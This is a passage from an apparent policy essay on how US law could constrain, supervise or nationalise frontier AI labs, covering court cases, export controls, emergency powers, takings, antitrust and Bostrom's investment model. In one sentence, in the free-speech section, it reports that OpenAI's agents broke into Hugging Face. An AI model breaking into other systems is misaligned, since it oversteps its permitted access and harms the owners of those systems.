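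The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the 2018 Act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. They concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and considered it his job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 Act's broader wording may explain part of the difference from the California result, but the judges also deferred more to the military. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the department's access to AI during a war.

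On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Unless a higher court reverses Lin's ruling, the government cannot extend that exclusion to every agency or to contractors' private business.

The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a company it does not own. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. Most of the pressure came from this threat to its other business. Anthropic could resist because it had many private customers and a court acted within a month. A lab that depended on federal contracts would probably have given in.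 Hegseth also told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so competition between labs weakened Anthropic's position.

The department wanted fewer limits on a finished model, and the dispute did not concern training. But a later administration could use its purchasing power to limit training, by refusing to buy from any lab that starts a large run without government consent. Lin's ruling might not prevent that, since it leaves agencies free to choose their suppliers. However, a lab with enough private business could ignore the condition.

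### Can export controls cover a model on a public website?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to release technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement by private letter to a single company, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

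Export control law clearly covers some transfers. If Anthropic sent a copy of its weights to a data centre in Canada, it would be exporting software. If it showed a foreign engineer the source code for training a controlled model, that would count as an export even in San Francisco. But a person who types a question into a website receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Since 2009 Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use American computers over the internet is a service, not in itself an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

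The government could reply that the model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as a working tool for breaking into computers. That would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for restricting every use of the model, including help with a school essay. The June letter therefore probably went beyond the statute in covering ordinary online use, though its restrictions on weights and technical know-how were easier to defend. Companies have trouble testing this in court because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual review of agency action. A challenger has to argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers or breached the Constitution.

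Commerce's regulations also exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, so export controls can apply to a lab's weights only until the lab publishes them.

An export rule cannot stop American staff from training a model on American computers, though it can stop their foreign colleagues from working on it. The statute does not give the government control over domestic use, but the June letter did, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities. The government would lose that control once labs could check nationality reliably.

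### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in property after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. An American lab's fear that its own model is dangerous would not qualify as such a threat, but a rival state's attempt to steal the model might. The property must also involve some foreign interest.

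The Act could cover some training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Ordering such a customer to stop would go only a little further. To apply the Act to an American lab's own run, government lawyers would have to rely on a foreign connection, such as the lab's foreign shareholders. Anthropic has taken money from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, but a court could easily decide that a small shareholding does not make the company's computers foreign property.

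Congress has also exempted information and informational materials from the Act. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A chatbot company would make the same argument. The Act also does not let the president take ownership of an American company, because it permits confiscation only of certain foreign property, after an attack or during armed hostilities.

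### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military got its supplies. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials, forbid hoarding and demand information from industry. President Biden based his 2023 reporting rule for large training runs on the power to demand information, and nobody challenged the rule in court.

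In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American law could constrain dangerous AI, Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could support more than this. They think a generous reading might let the president make cloud companies prioritize customers the government has vetted, or refuse those it hasn't. But Congress wrote the Act to increase supplies, and an approval rule would restrict them. Advanced chips may count as scarce materials, but model weights do not, because anyone who has them can copy them.

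A president might still stop a run indirectly. If the military placed a priority order for 100,000 chips with the cloud company that a lab rents from, the lab could lose the computers it needed. The order would have to meet a real defence need, and a judge who saw the chips going unused would suspect that its purpose was to stop the run.

Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic raises different legal questions. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. It is also unclear whether the government can demand a product that does not exist yet, such as a version of Claude trained to accept tasks it now refuses. Forcing a lab to retrain a model would go further than requiring it to fill the government's order for an existing model first.

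### Secrecy rules

The executive branch can classify information that it owns or controls, including work that a lab does for it under contract, but it has no general power to classify a private lab's discoveries. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment someone works it out, even at a private lab or a university. If a model generated a nuclear weapon design by itself, that design might therefore be legally secret, which would give the Energy Department some authority over it.

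Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Such a law could limit who works on a training method and forbid its publication. People with clearance could still use the method, so the law would do more to prevent theft than to protect the public from a dangerous training run.

Enforcement would also be harder than the nuclear example suggests. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence would reveal more secrets. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, and the government dropped the case. A useful training method could spread even faster, and people could try parts of it on ordinary computers.

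### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them under government direction. Truman argued that his duties as president and commander-in-chief allowed him to keep steel production going.

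The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and found neither source here. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the president seize plants to settle strikes but decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added the test that courts still use, under which a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority, weakest when he acts against its will, and quite uncertain where Congress has said nothing.

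A president who sent troops or officials into a lab today without a statute would have a legal case much like Truman's, and probably a weaker one. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Truman had found it too slow, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain priority orders for the armed forces. But it applies only to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for military or nuclear use, and no court has decided whether a general-purpose model qualifies. It also requires that a company has refused to produce something, so it does not fit a lab that insists on training.

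A licensing statute avoids Truman's difficulty because Congress has authorised the official who refuses the licence. The lab could still argue that the official had misread the law, but it would find it harder to argue that the scheme usurped Congress's power. If Congress authorised nationalisation, the president's legal authority would likewise be at its strongest, but the government would have to pay for the lab.

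### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so a takeover of the company would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The government may also have to pay for temporary control. After it took over coal mines in 1943, the Supreme Court held that the government owed one mine owner for operating losses.

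The government would still owe compensation if it took only the model weights. The lab would keep its original copy, but much of the weights' value comes from nobody else having them. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. However, the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim for secret data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved if, at the time, the law already gave notice that the agency might use or disclose them. Congress could similarly make access to weights a condition of a licence, as long as the labs knew the terms beforehand.

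The government usually owes no compensation for refusing a licence, even if the company loses a great deal. Courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A lab that bought chips after Congress had announced an approval rule could hardly claim that it expected to train without approval. A lab that had already spent a billion dollars on a run when the rule arrived would have a stronger claim. Mark and Scher don't examine the subject but warn that such sunk investments might require compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation. That ruling would help the government defend a temporary pause, but would be less helpful for a pause with no end date.

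A government may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying for its value. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees cut down because they carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. The same principle might apply to destroying a model that had escaped its developer's control, but it probably wouldn't apply if the government seized the model for its own use.

### Free speech for code and models

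Labs could also argue that code and models are speech. The argument dates from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for his encryption software. Courts treated source code that people read and discuss as a form of expression. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, at least in academic work. They think it probably does not protect weights, because these are billions of numbers that control a machine and from which a human reader can learn almost nothing. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

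A limit on computation is the easiest rule to defend because it applies whatever the model will say, and security conditions are similar. Release rules are harder to defend because testers have to read what a model writes, and people use its output to express themselves. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons depends on content, so a court might apply its strictest test and ask whether the rule is closely fitted to a compelling need. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help the government defend rules on biological weapons, but that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. They wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a small but real incident that the government can now cite.

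If a court treated an AI licence as a licence to speak, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. That burden on the government conflicts with most supporters' idea of training approval, in which the lab has to show that a run is safe enough. Congress could reduce the legal risk by basing the first decision on computation and security, and leaving tests of the model's output for later.

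Seizing a lab raises fewer questions about code and more about the government's motive. If the government took over a lab after its chief executive had criticised the president, it would face the same retaliation claim that Anthropic won in California. Officials would need records, made before the criticism, showing a separate reason for the seizure.

### Notice and a hearing

The government generally has to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something they are entitled to. Mark and Scher think a lab probably has no entitlement to a model it has not yet trained, although its spending on preparations could start to create one. An applicant therefore has a weaker claim to a hearing than a lab that already holds a licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether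 he might be liable. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless renewed, so that a lab does not gain a permanent right to train.

Officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards in a real emergency, such as when they find spoiled food in a warehouse. A partly trained model that was breaking into other computers would surely qualify, but general talk of national security would not be enough. The D.C. Circuit decided in August 2026, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and the unclassified evidence before labelling it a military company. Lin relied on that decision when she ruled for Anthropic.

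In a seizure, the owner's claim is strongest from the start, because the company already owns the computers and the weights. A licensing office can also be sued for treating similar labs differently. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue a village that demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. Mark and Scher advise regulators to record their evidence whenever they refuse one lab more often than others.

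### What only Congress could do

Congress would have to pass a law requiring developers to seek approval before training. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that relied on a general phrase in an old law to claim power over an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars would fail the 2022 test. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose governing statute lets it develop voluntary standards but not punish anyone for ignoring them.

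The new law would have to choose an agency. Smith suggests Commerce for its experience with export controls and model testing, or Energy for its supercomputers and its knowledge of nuclear secrets. He also considers a new commission, which would avoid Commerce's conflict between promoting and policing industry but would take longer to start.

Congress could also free that agency from the normal timetable for making rules. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review:

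90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That leaves out the time for drafting and for answering comments. If Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains is right, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by more than three-quarters in those 240 days. If the agency wanted to send ten or more labs the same questions, it would also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Agencies can skip public comment for good cause, and about a third of major federal rules have been issued without public comment, but a judge may reject the agency's reason for skipping it. In 2022 a judge struck down the government's mask rule for public transport partly on those grounds. An exemption written into the statute would be safer, and Congress could balance it by making each emergency rule expire after a few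 months.

Only Congress could transfer a healthy lab to the state against its owners' wishes. It would have to specify whether the government was taking shares, model weights, computers or all three, and provide the money to run the lab. The staff could still leave. For OpenAI alone, Congress would need to appropriate about $50 billion a year for computing at the company's 2026 rate of spending.

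## How would several firms compete under state security oversight?

Under supervised competition, several firms continue to build frontier models and sell them to the public, and private investors keep paying for their computing. The state vets the firms' staff, sets security rules for their data centres, watches their work from inside and decides whether the largest training runs may start.

The American defence industry is the nearest working example. Private shareholders own companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, usually with no government stake, but the government controls these companies much more closely than most firms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists these controls in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025): security clearances, limits on what foreigners may learn, officials stationed at contractors' plants, priority orders and reviews of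 foreign investment. The private reactors that Congress allowed in 1954 operated under similar controls.

Defence contractors accept these terms largely because the government is their main customer. Frontier labs have many other customers, so Congress would have to impose the terms by law.

### What the supervisors would do

Vetting would start with people who have access to the model weights. Investigators would check an engineer's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts before granting her access, as they already do for anyone who handles classified work. American clearances normally go only to citizens, and labs employ many foreigners, so a lab could lose much of its research staff under a rule copied from defence work. A narrower rule would let uncleared researchers experiment on smaller models but not access frontier weights.

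The data centre needs protection against both burglars and hackers. One simple measure is to limit how fast data can leave the site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the outgoing connection carries at most 1 megabyte per second, a thief who used all of it would need

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

to copy the weights, which gives guards time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They work best at a site used only for training, because a site that serves millions of customers has to send out much more data. They also do nothing about an employee who carries out a disk. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal model weights in 2024, and thought that labs would need help from the security services to withstand the most capable states.

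On-site monitors would check that the lab's computers were performing the run it had declared, watch the tests, and report incidents directly to the regulator. The Defense Contract Management Agency already stations staff at weapons plants to check production and quality. For AI labs, such monitoring has so far only been promised or drafted. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would match an Anthropic commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

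In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

| Measure | In place in the United States, December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | For classified work | For everyone who can reach frontier weights |
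| Protected data centres | For classified work; labs otherwise choose their own security | Federal standards with inspections |
| Government monitors on site | None publicly known at frontier labs | Resident evaluators |
| Early state access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Consent for large runs | None | Training licences |
| Limits on publishing and export | Export controls of disputed reach; labs may publish weights | Approval before a lab publishes weights |

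### Soft nationalisation as a forecast

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the United States would move towards closer control of its AI labs without ever deciding to nationalise them. They called this process soft nationalisation and described thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. For example, limits on development range from a duty to report large training runs, through prior approval and licensing, to a ban. Government shareholding ranges from a minority stake (perhaps 10 to 25 per cent) to a full buyout. Other levers would restrict a lab's customers, its chips, its researchers' travel or the publication of its results.

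They expected control to grow because American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect military power, and the US government treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. Officials would respond to each new security worry by adopting enough controls to address it. In one of their scenarios, the United States learns in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of autonomous drones. It responds by requiring clearances for key researchers, controlling how research is shared, placing government representatives on the labs' boards and requiring permits for the newest chips.

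Cheng and Katzke thought full nationalisation was unlikely. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing that lead. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business, so a seizure would meet enormous resistance from shareholders and in court. Most importantly, the government could get nearly everything it wanted through less drastic measures. They thought it would take over a whole company only as a last resort, as in another of their scenarios, where a biotechnology start-up finds an easy way to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

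Cheng and Katzke's forecast of the limits of government control has held up fairly well. As they predicted, the government has not nationalised a lab or forced American labs to slow down while China continues. When the industry's leaders called for regulation in September 2026, Trump rejected it and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

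Government control has not grown steadily, though. Trump revoked the requirement to report large training runs in January 2025 and dropped the export rule for model weights four months later. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and in August a judge struck down many of the government's other measures against the company. Officials have imposed strict measures in a crisis and lifted them soon afterwards, so a lab cannot assume that the next measure will be only slightly stricter than the last.

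The forecast is also hard to refute, because the thirteen sets of levers cover almost anything a government might do to a company. One early reader objected that contracts and routine monitoring are ordinary regulation, and that calling them nationalisation of any kind could put off people who would otherwise accept them. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term doesn't fit the milder levers well. It is more accurate when the state has a say in whom a lab hires, which models it trains and who may buy them.

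### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

Bostrom proposes keeping AI companies private, letting people around the world buy shares in them, and having the state where they are based regulate them closely. He calls this Open Global Investment and considers it an improved version of the current system. He is not strongly committed to it, and published it mainly so that people could compare it with proposals for a state-run or international project.

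Anyone, in any country, could buy ordinary shares. Foreign governments could too, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and the most powerful shares to founders and other key parties. As an illustration, Bostrom gives the three classes 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose that 90 of every 100 shares are ordinary, 9 are in the middle class and 1 is in the top class. The votes then come to

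90 × 1 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,180

The owner of the single top share has 85 per cent of the votes. The ordinary shareholders receive 90 per cent of the profits but have less than 8 per cent of the votes. A structure like this would spread profits much more widely than control.

Bostrom argues that his model is still fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they owned a state project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares. But a small group of founders, staff and early investors owns much of a typical AI lab, so its shares are probably distributed less evenly than shares in general. His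 model is fairer by this measure only if the labs sell their shares widely.

The host government would regulate each company and could support it with subsidies or tax breaks. As regulator, it could stop the company from developing or deploying a model, require staff vetting and measures against espionage, and place its own representatives inside the company. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

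Investors might not believe those promises, so Bostrom suggests ways to make them harder to break. A company could put some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. These safeguards conflict with supervised competition, because every extra site gives thieves another target, and a host state that cannot seize the weights may be unable to secure them in an emergency.

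### Why both the company and the state must agree

In Bostrom's model, a private project goes ahead only if both the company and the host government want it to, so either can stop a project it considers too dangerous. A state project needs only the government's agreement, so one bad decision is enough for a disaster.

The second veto helps most when there is only one company. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs could each build the same dangerous model, and that each would independently refuse to do so with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

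1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Bostrom acknowledges that a company that gives up a harmful but profitable product may leave the market to a competitor. With several firms, most of the restraint therefore has to come from the government's veto. His paper takes no position on whether there should be one company or many.

The two vetoes also have to be independent. A lab that depends on state contracts will hesitate to refuse what officials want, and a government that owns part of the lab or depends on its models will hesitate to block them.

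### Objections to the model, and Bostrom's replies

When Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected that the model would give enormous wealth to founders and investors who had, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. Dai said he had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to add to the danger. Bostrom replied that these people had acted under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily. Bostrom's reply addresses unfairness better than it addresses incentives, because investors who expect to keep most of their gains still have a reason to fund the next risky lab.

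Another reader thought the model amounted to letting companies do as they liked, with no plan for a company or an AI that tried to take over the world. Bostrom replied that the government would regulate the companies, possibly in a close partnership, and that every way of organising AI development risks a takeover. That is true, but his model then depends on good regulation, which he leaves others to design. Government approval of training runs could be part of that regulation.

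A third objection was that the profit motive corrupts companies, and that insiders might train a superintelligent model to favour themselves over everyone else, including other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He admitted that this might depend on how far one trusts the particular people in charge.

Others pointed out that China has weaker property rights and more party interference in companies. Bostrom accepted that this makes the model less likely to work there, but he thought it would still be better than the alternatives if investors could get reliable assurances. He also conceded that his model was not the way to stop the development of very capable AI altogether, as some readers wanted.

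### One model under three arrangements

Suppose the earlier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs $1 billion and produces a model that would earn $5 billion if the lab could sell it freely.

A licensed firm designs the training run, gets permission and then has little contact with the regulator until the next test is due. The firm's engineers work with the weights, and officials see the weights only if the licence requires it. After training, the firm decides when to launch, unless a separate rule requires approval for release.

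A supervised firm designs its own training run and raises its own money, but only staff with security clearance can work on the run, and the data centre must meet state standards. Monitors watch from the first day and can call for a halt. Before release, the security services test the model. They may ask for changes, reserve some of its hacking abilities for government use or forbid sales to certain countries.

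A state contractor builds what the government orders. Officials set the goal, budget and schedule, and the government owns the weights. The firm provides engineers and methods, and it may never be allowed to sell the model.

| Step | Question | Licensed firm | Supervised firm | State contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Who decides? | The firm, with the regulator's consent | The firm, with consent for the run, the site and the staff | The state |
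| | Who sees the weights of earlier models? | The firm, and testers if the law requires it | Cleared staff and state monitors | Cleared staff and officials |
| | Who stands to profit? | The firm's investors | The firm's investors | The firm, from its fee |
| Training | Who decides whether to continue? | The firm; the regulator at set tests | The firm; monitors can call for a halt at any time | The state |
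| | Who sees the weights? | The firm's engineers | Cleared engineers and monitors | Cleared engineers and officials |
| | Who gains or loses financially? | The firm's investors pay for the run | The firm's investors pay for the run and the extra security | The state pays; the firm earns its fee |
| Release | Who decides? | The firm, unless it also needs a release licence | The firm and the state together | The state |
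| | Who sees the weights? | The firm, or everyone if it may publish them | The firm and the state | The state and its contractor |
| | Who profits? | The firm | The firm, from the customers it may serve | The state, through its use of the model |

The licensed firm makes $4 billion before tax. Suppose the supervised firm spends $200 million more on security and loses a fifth of its sales because of limits on foreign customers. It makes

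$5 billion − $1 billion − $1 billion − $0.2 billion = $2.8 billion

The contractor makes far less. For research contracts that repay a company's costs and add a fixed fee, American law caps the fee at 15 per cent of the estimated cost, which is $150 million in this example. A supervised firm therefore still has a strong reason to be first, while a contractor has less reason to rush or to take on the work.

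### Would oversight slow the race?

By July 2026, many people inside the labs thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the labs wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

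A simple game shows how oversight could help. Two labs each choose whether to take extra time for safety or to rush. If both take the time, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose monitors detect rushing with probability d and the regulator imposes a penalty F. Taking the time is better as long as

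d × F > 1

On-site monitors raise the chance of detection, d, and the power to withdraw a licence raises the penalty, F. A penalty slightly above 1 would be enough if monitors caught nine cases out of ten, but it would have to exceed 5 if they caught only one in five.

Labs could still race in ways the monitors did not watch, such as by running small experiments or improving their data. Foreign labs would be outside the system, and a government worried about them might press its own firms to speed up. Security oversight also has a narrower aim than slowing the race. A state that only wanted to stop theft could approve every well-guarded run, however fast the labs were moving.

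Monitoring can make a race worse if the labs learn about each other through it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rose with the number of teams, their hostility to one another, and how much each knew about the others' abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to give up more safety. Officials who visit several labs should therefore not share what they learn at one lab with the others.

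Shared ownership might reduce hostility between competitors. An investor with shares in every lab gains less from one lab beating another. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with a stake in American labs would likewise feel less pressure to race against them, but he expects only a small effect, because a rival state would still worry about depending on American technology for its defence.

### The antitrust problem

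Without a government order, labs that agree to slow down together may break the law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

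Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior lab employees acknowledged strong competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

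The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. A company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to follow it, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that companies' similar behaviour does not by itself show a conspiracy. The six-week delay Anthropic disclosed in November was its own decision. Altman's reply to Amodei may be harder for OpenAI's lawyers to explain, because he wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work.

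A real agreement to pause would carry much more legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like one of these. A court might make an exception for a catastrophic risk, but safety is a doubtful defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. A company that lost would have to pay three times the harm it had caused.

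To make a pause credible, labs need to commit themselves to it, verify each other's compliance and punish cheating, but each of these steps helps a plaintiff prove in court that an agreement exists. Felstead considers it safer for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Under this arrangement, one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's product.

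Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that discuss when to release models could easily discuss prices too. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but favours a narrow one with conditions. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, companies would have limited protection, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Constantin points out that Europe has no equivalent body that could grant a waiver.

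Another route is the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve a voluntary agreement between companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Applying it to a pause would be harder, because the Act is mainly meant to increase supplies, and the Attorney General would have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose.

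Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required labs to stop at a certain level of capability, because each lab would be obeying the law. Training approval has the same advantage, as long as each lab applies separately and the regulator decides. The companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961.

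An official's private request gives labs much less protection from antitrust liability than a written order would. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices by showing that federal officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Under de facto licensing, labs that slowed down together because the SI Force had asked them to might therefore have no defence.

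### Should the government own shares in the labs?

Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reported that Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to American sovereign funds. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

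According to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI hoped that offering the government a stake would ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over whether Americans should share in the industry's profits. A stake would address the concern about profits, but it could make the concern about risks worse, because the government would lose money whenever it blocked a model. If a company were worth $1 trillion and blocking a model cut its value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion.

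But the government already has a larger interest than that in the labs' success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. The greater danger is a stake in some labs and not in others. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, officials would have a financial reason to approve OpenAI's runs and delay Anthropic's. Equal stakes in every lab, as Altman reportedly suggested, would remove most of that bias but still favour existing labs over newcomers.

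The government's recent deals with other companies gave it very different amounts of control. When it took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That year it also approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in return for a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI lab could include a veto over large training runs. The government could then block runs without a licensing law, but only at that company, and probably without published standards or a right to a hearing.

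### When the overseer is also a customer

A government that buys a lab's models has reasons to be either too lenient or too harsh in regulating them. A department that depends on a model may be reluctant to accept that it is dangerous, while one that wants better contract terms can threaten to refuse approval on safety grounds. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may put heavy pressure on a company over a contract. If training runs required government approval, officials could also threaten to block the company's next model.

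The security services also have a conflict of interest. The June 2026 order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as covered frontier models, but the agency also breaks into foreign computers for intelligence. It has a use for abilities that a safety regulator might want a lab to remove. It might also want a lab to keep quiet about the software flaws a model finds, so that the agency can exploit them before anyone fixes them.

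The agency that approves training runs should not be the one that buys or uses the models. The Defense Department and the NSA could still advise it on weapons and hacking, but in writing, so that a court or congressional committee could later see what they asked for. A law could also bar the approving agency from considering whether a lab had accepted a government contract. A president who controlled all the agencies could still press them towards the same answer. A commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss would offer more protection, if the courts allowed Congress to create one.

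## Would one state-run project be safer than several supervised firms?

A centralised project would bring a country's frontier AI development into one programme that the state runs or directs. Competing labs would merge into it, work for it as contractors or stop training frontier models. Supporters hope it would end the race between domestic labs and protect model weights better than private firms can. Critics fear that a few officials would control the country's most powerful technology, with no competitor to hold them back.

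### Who has called for a single project

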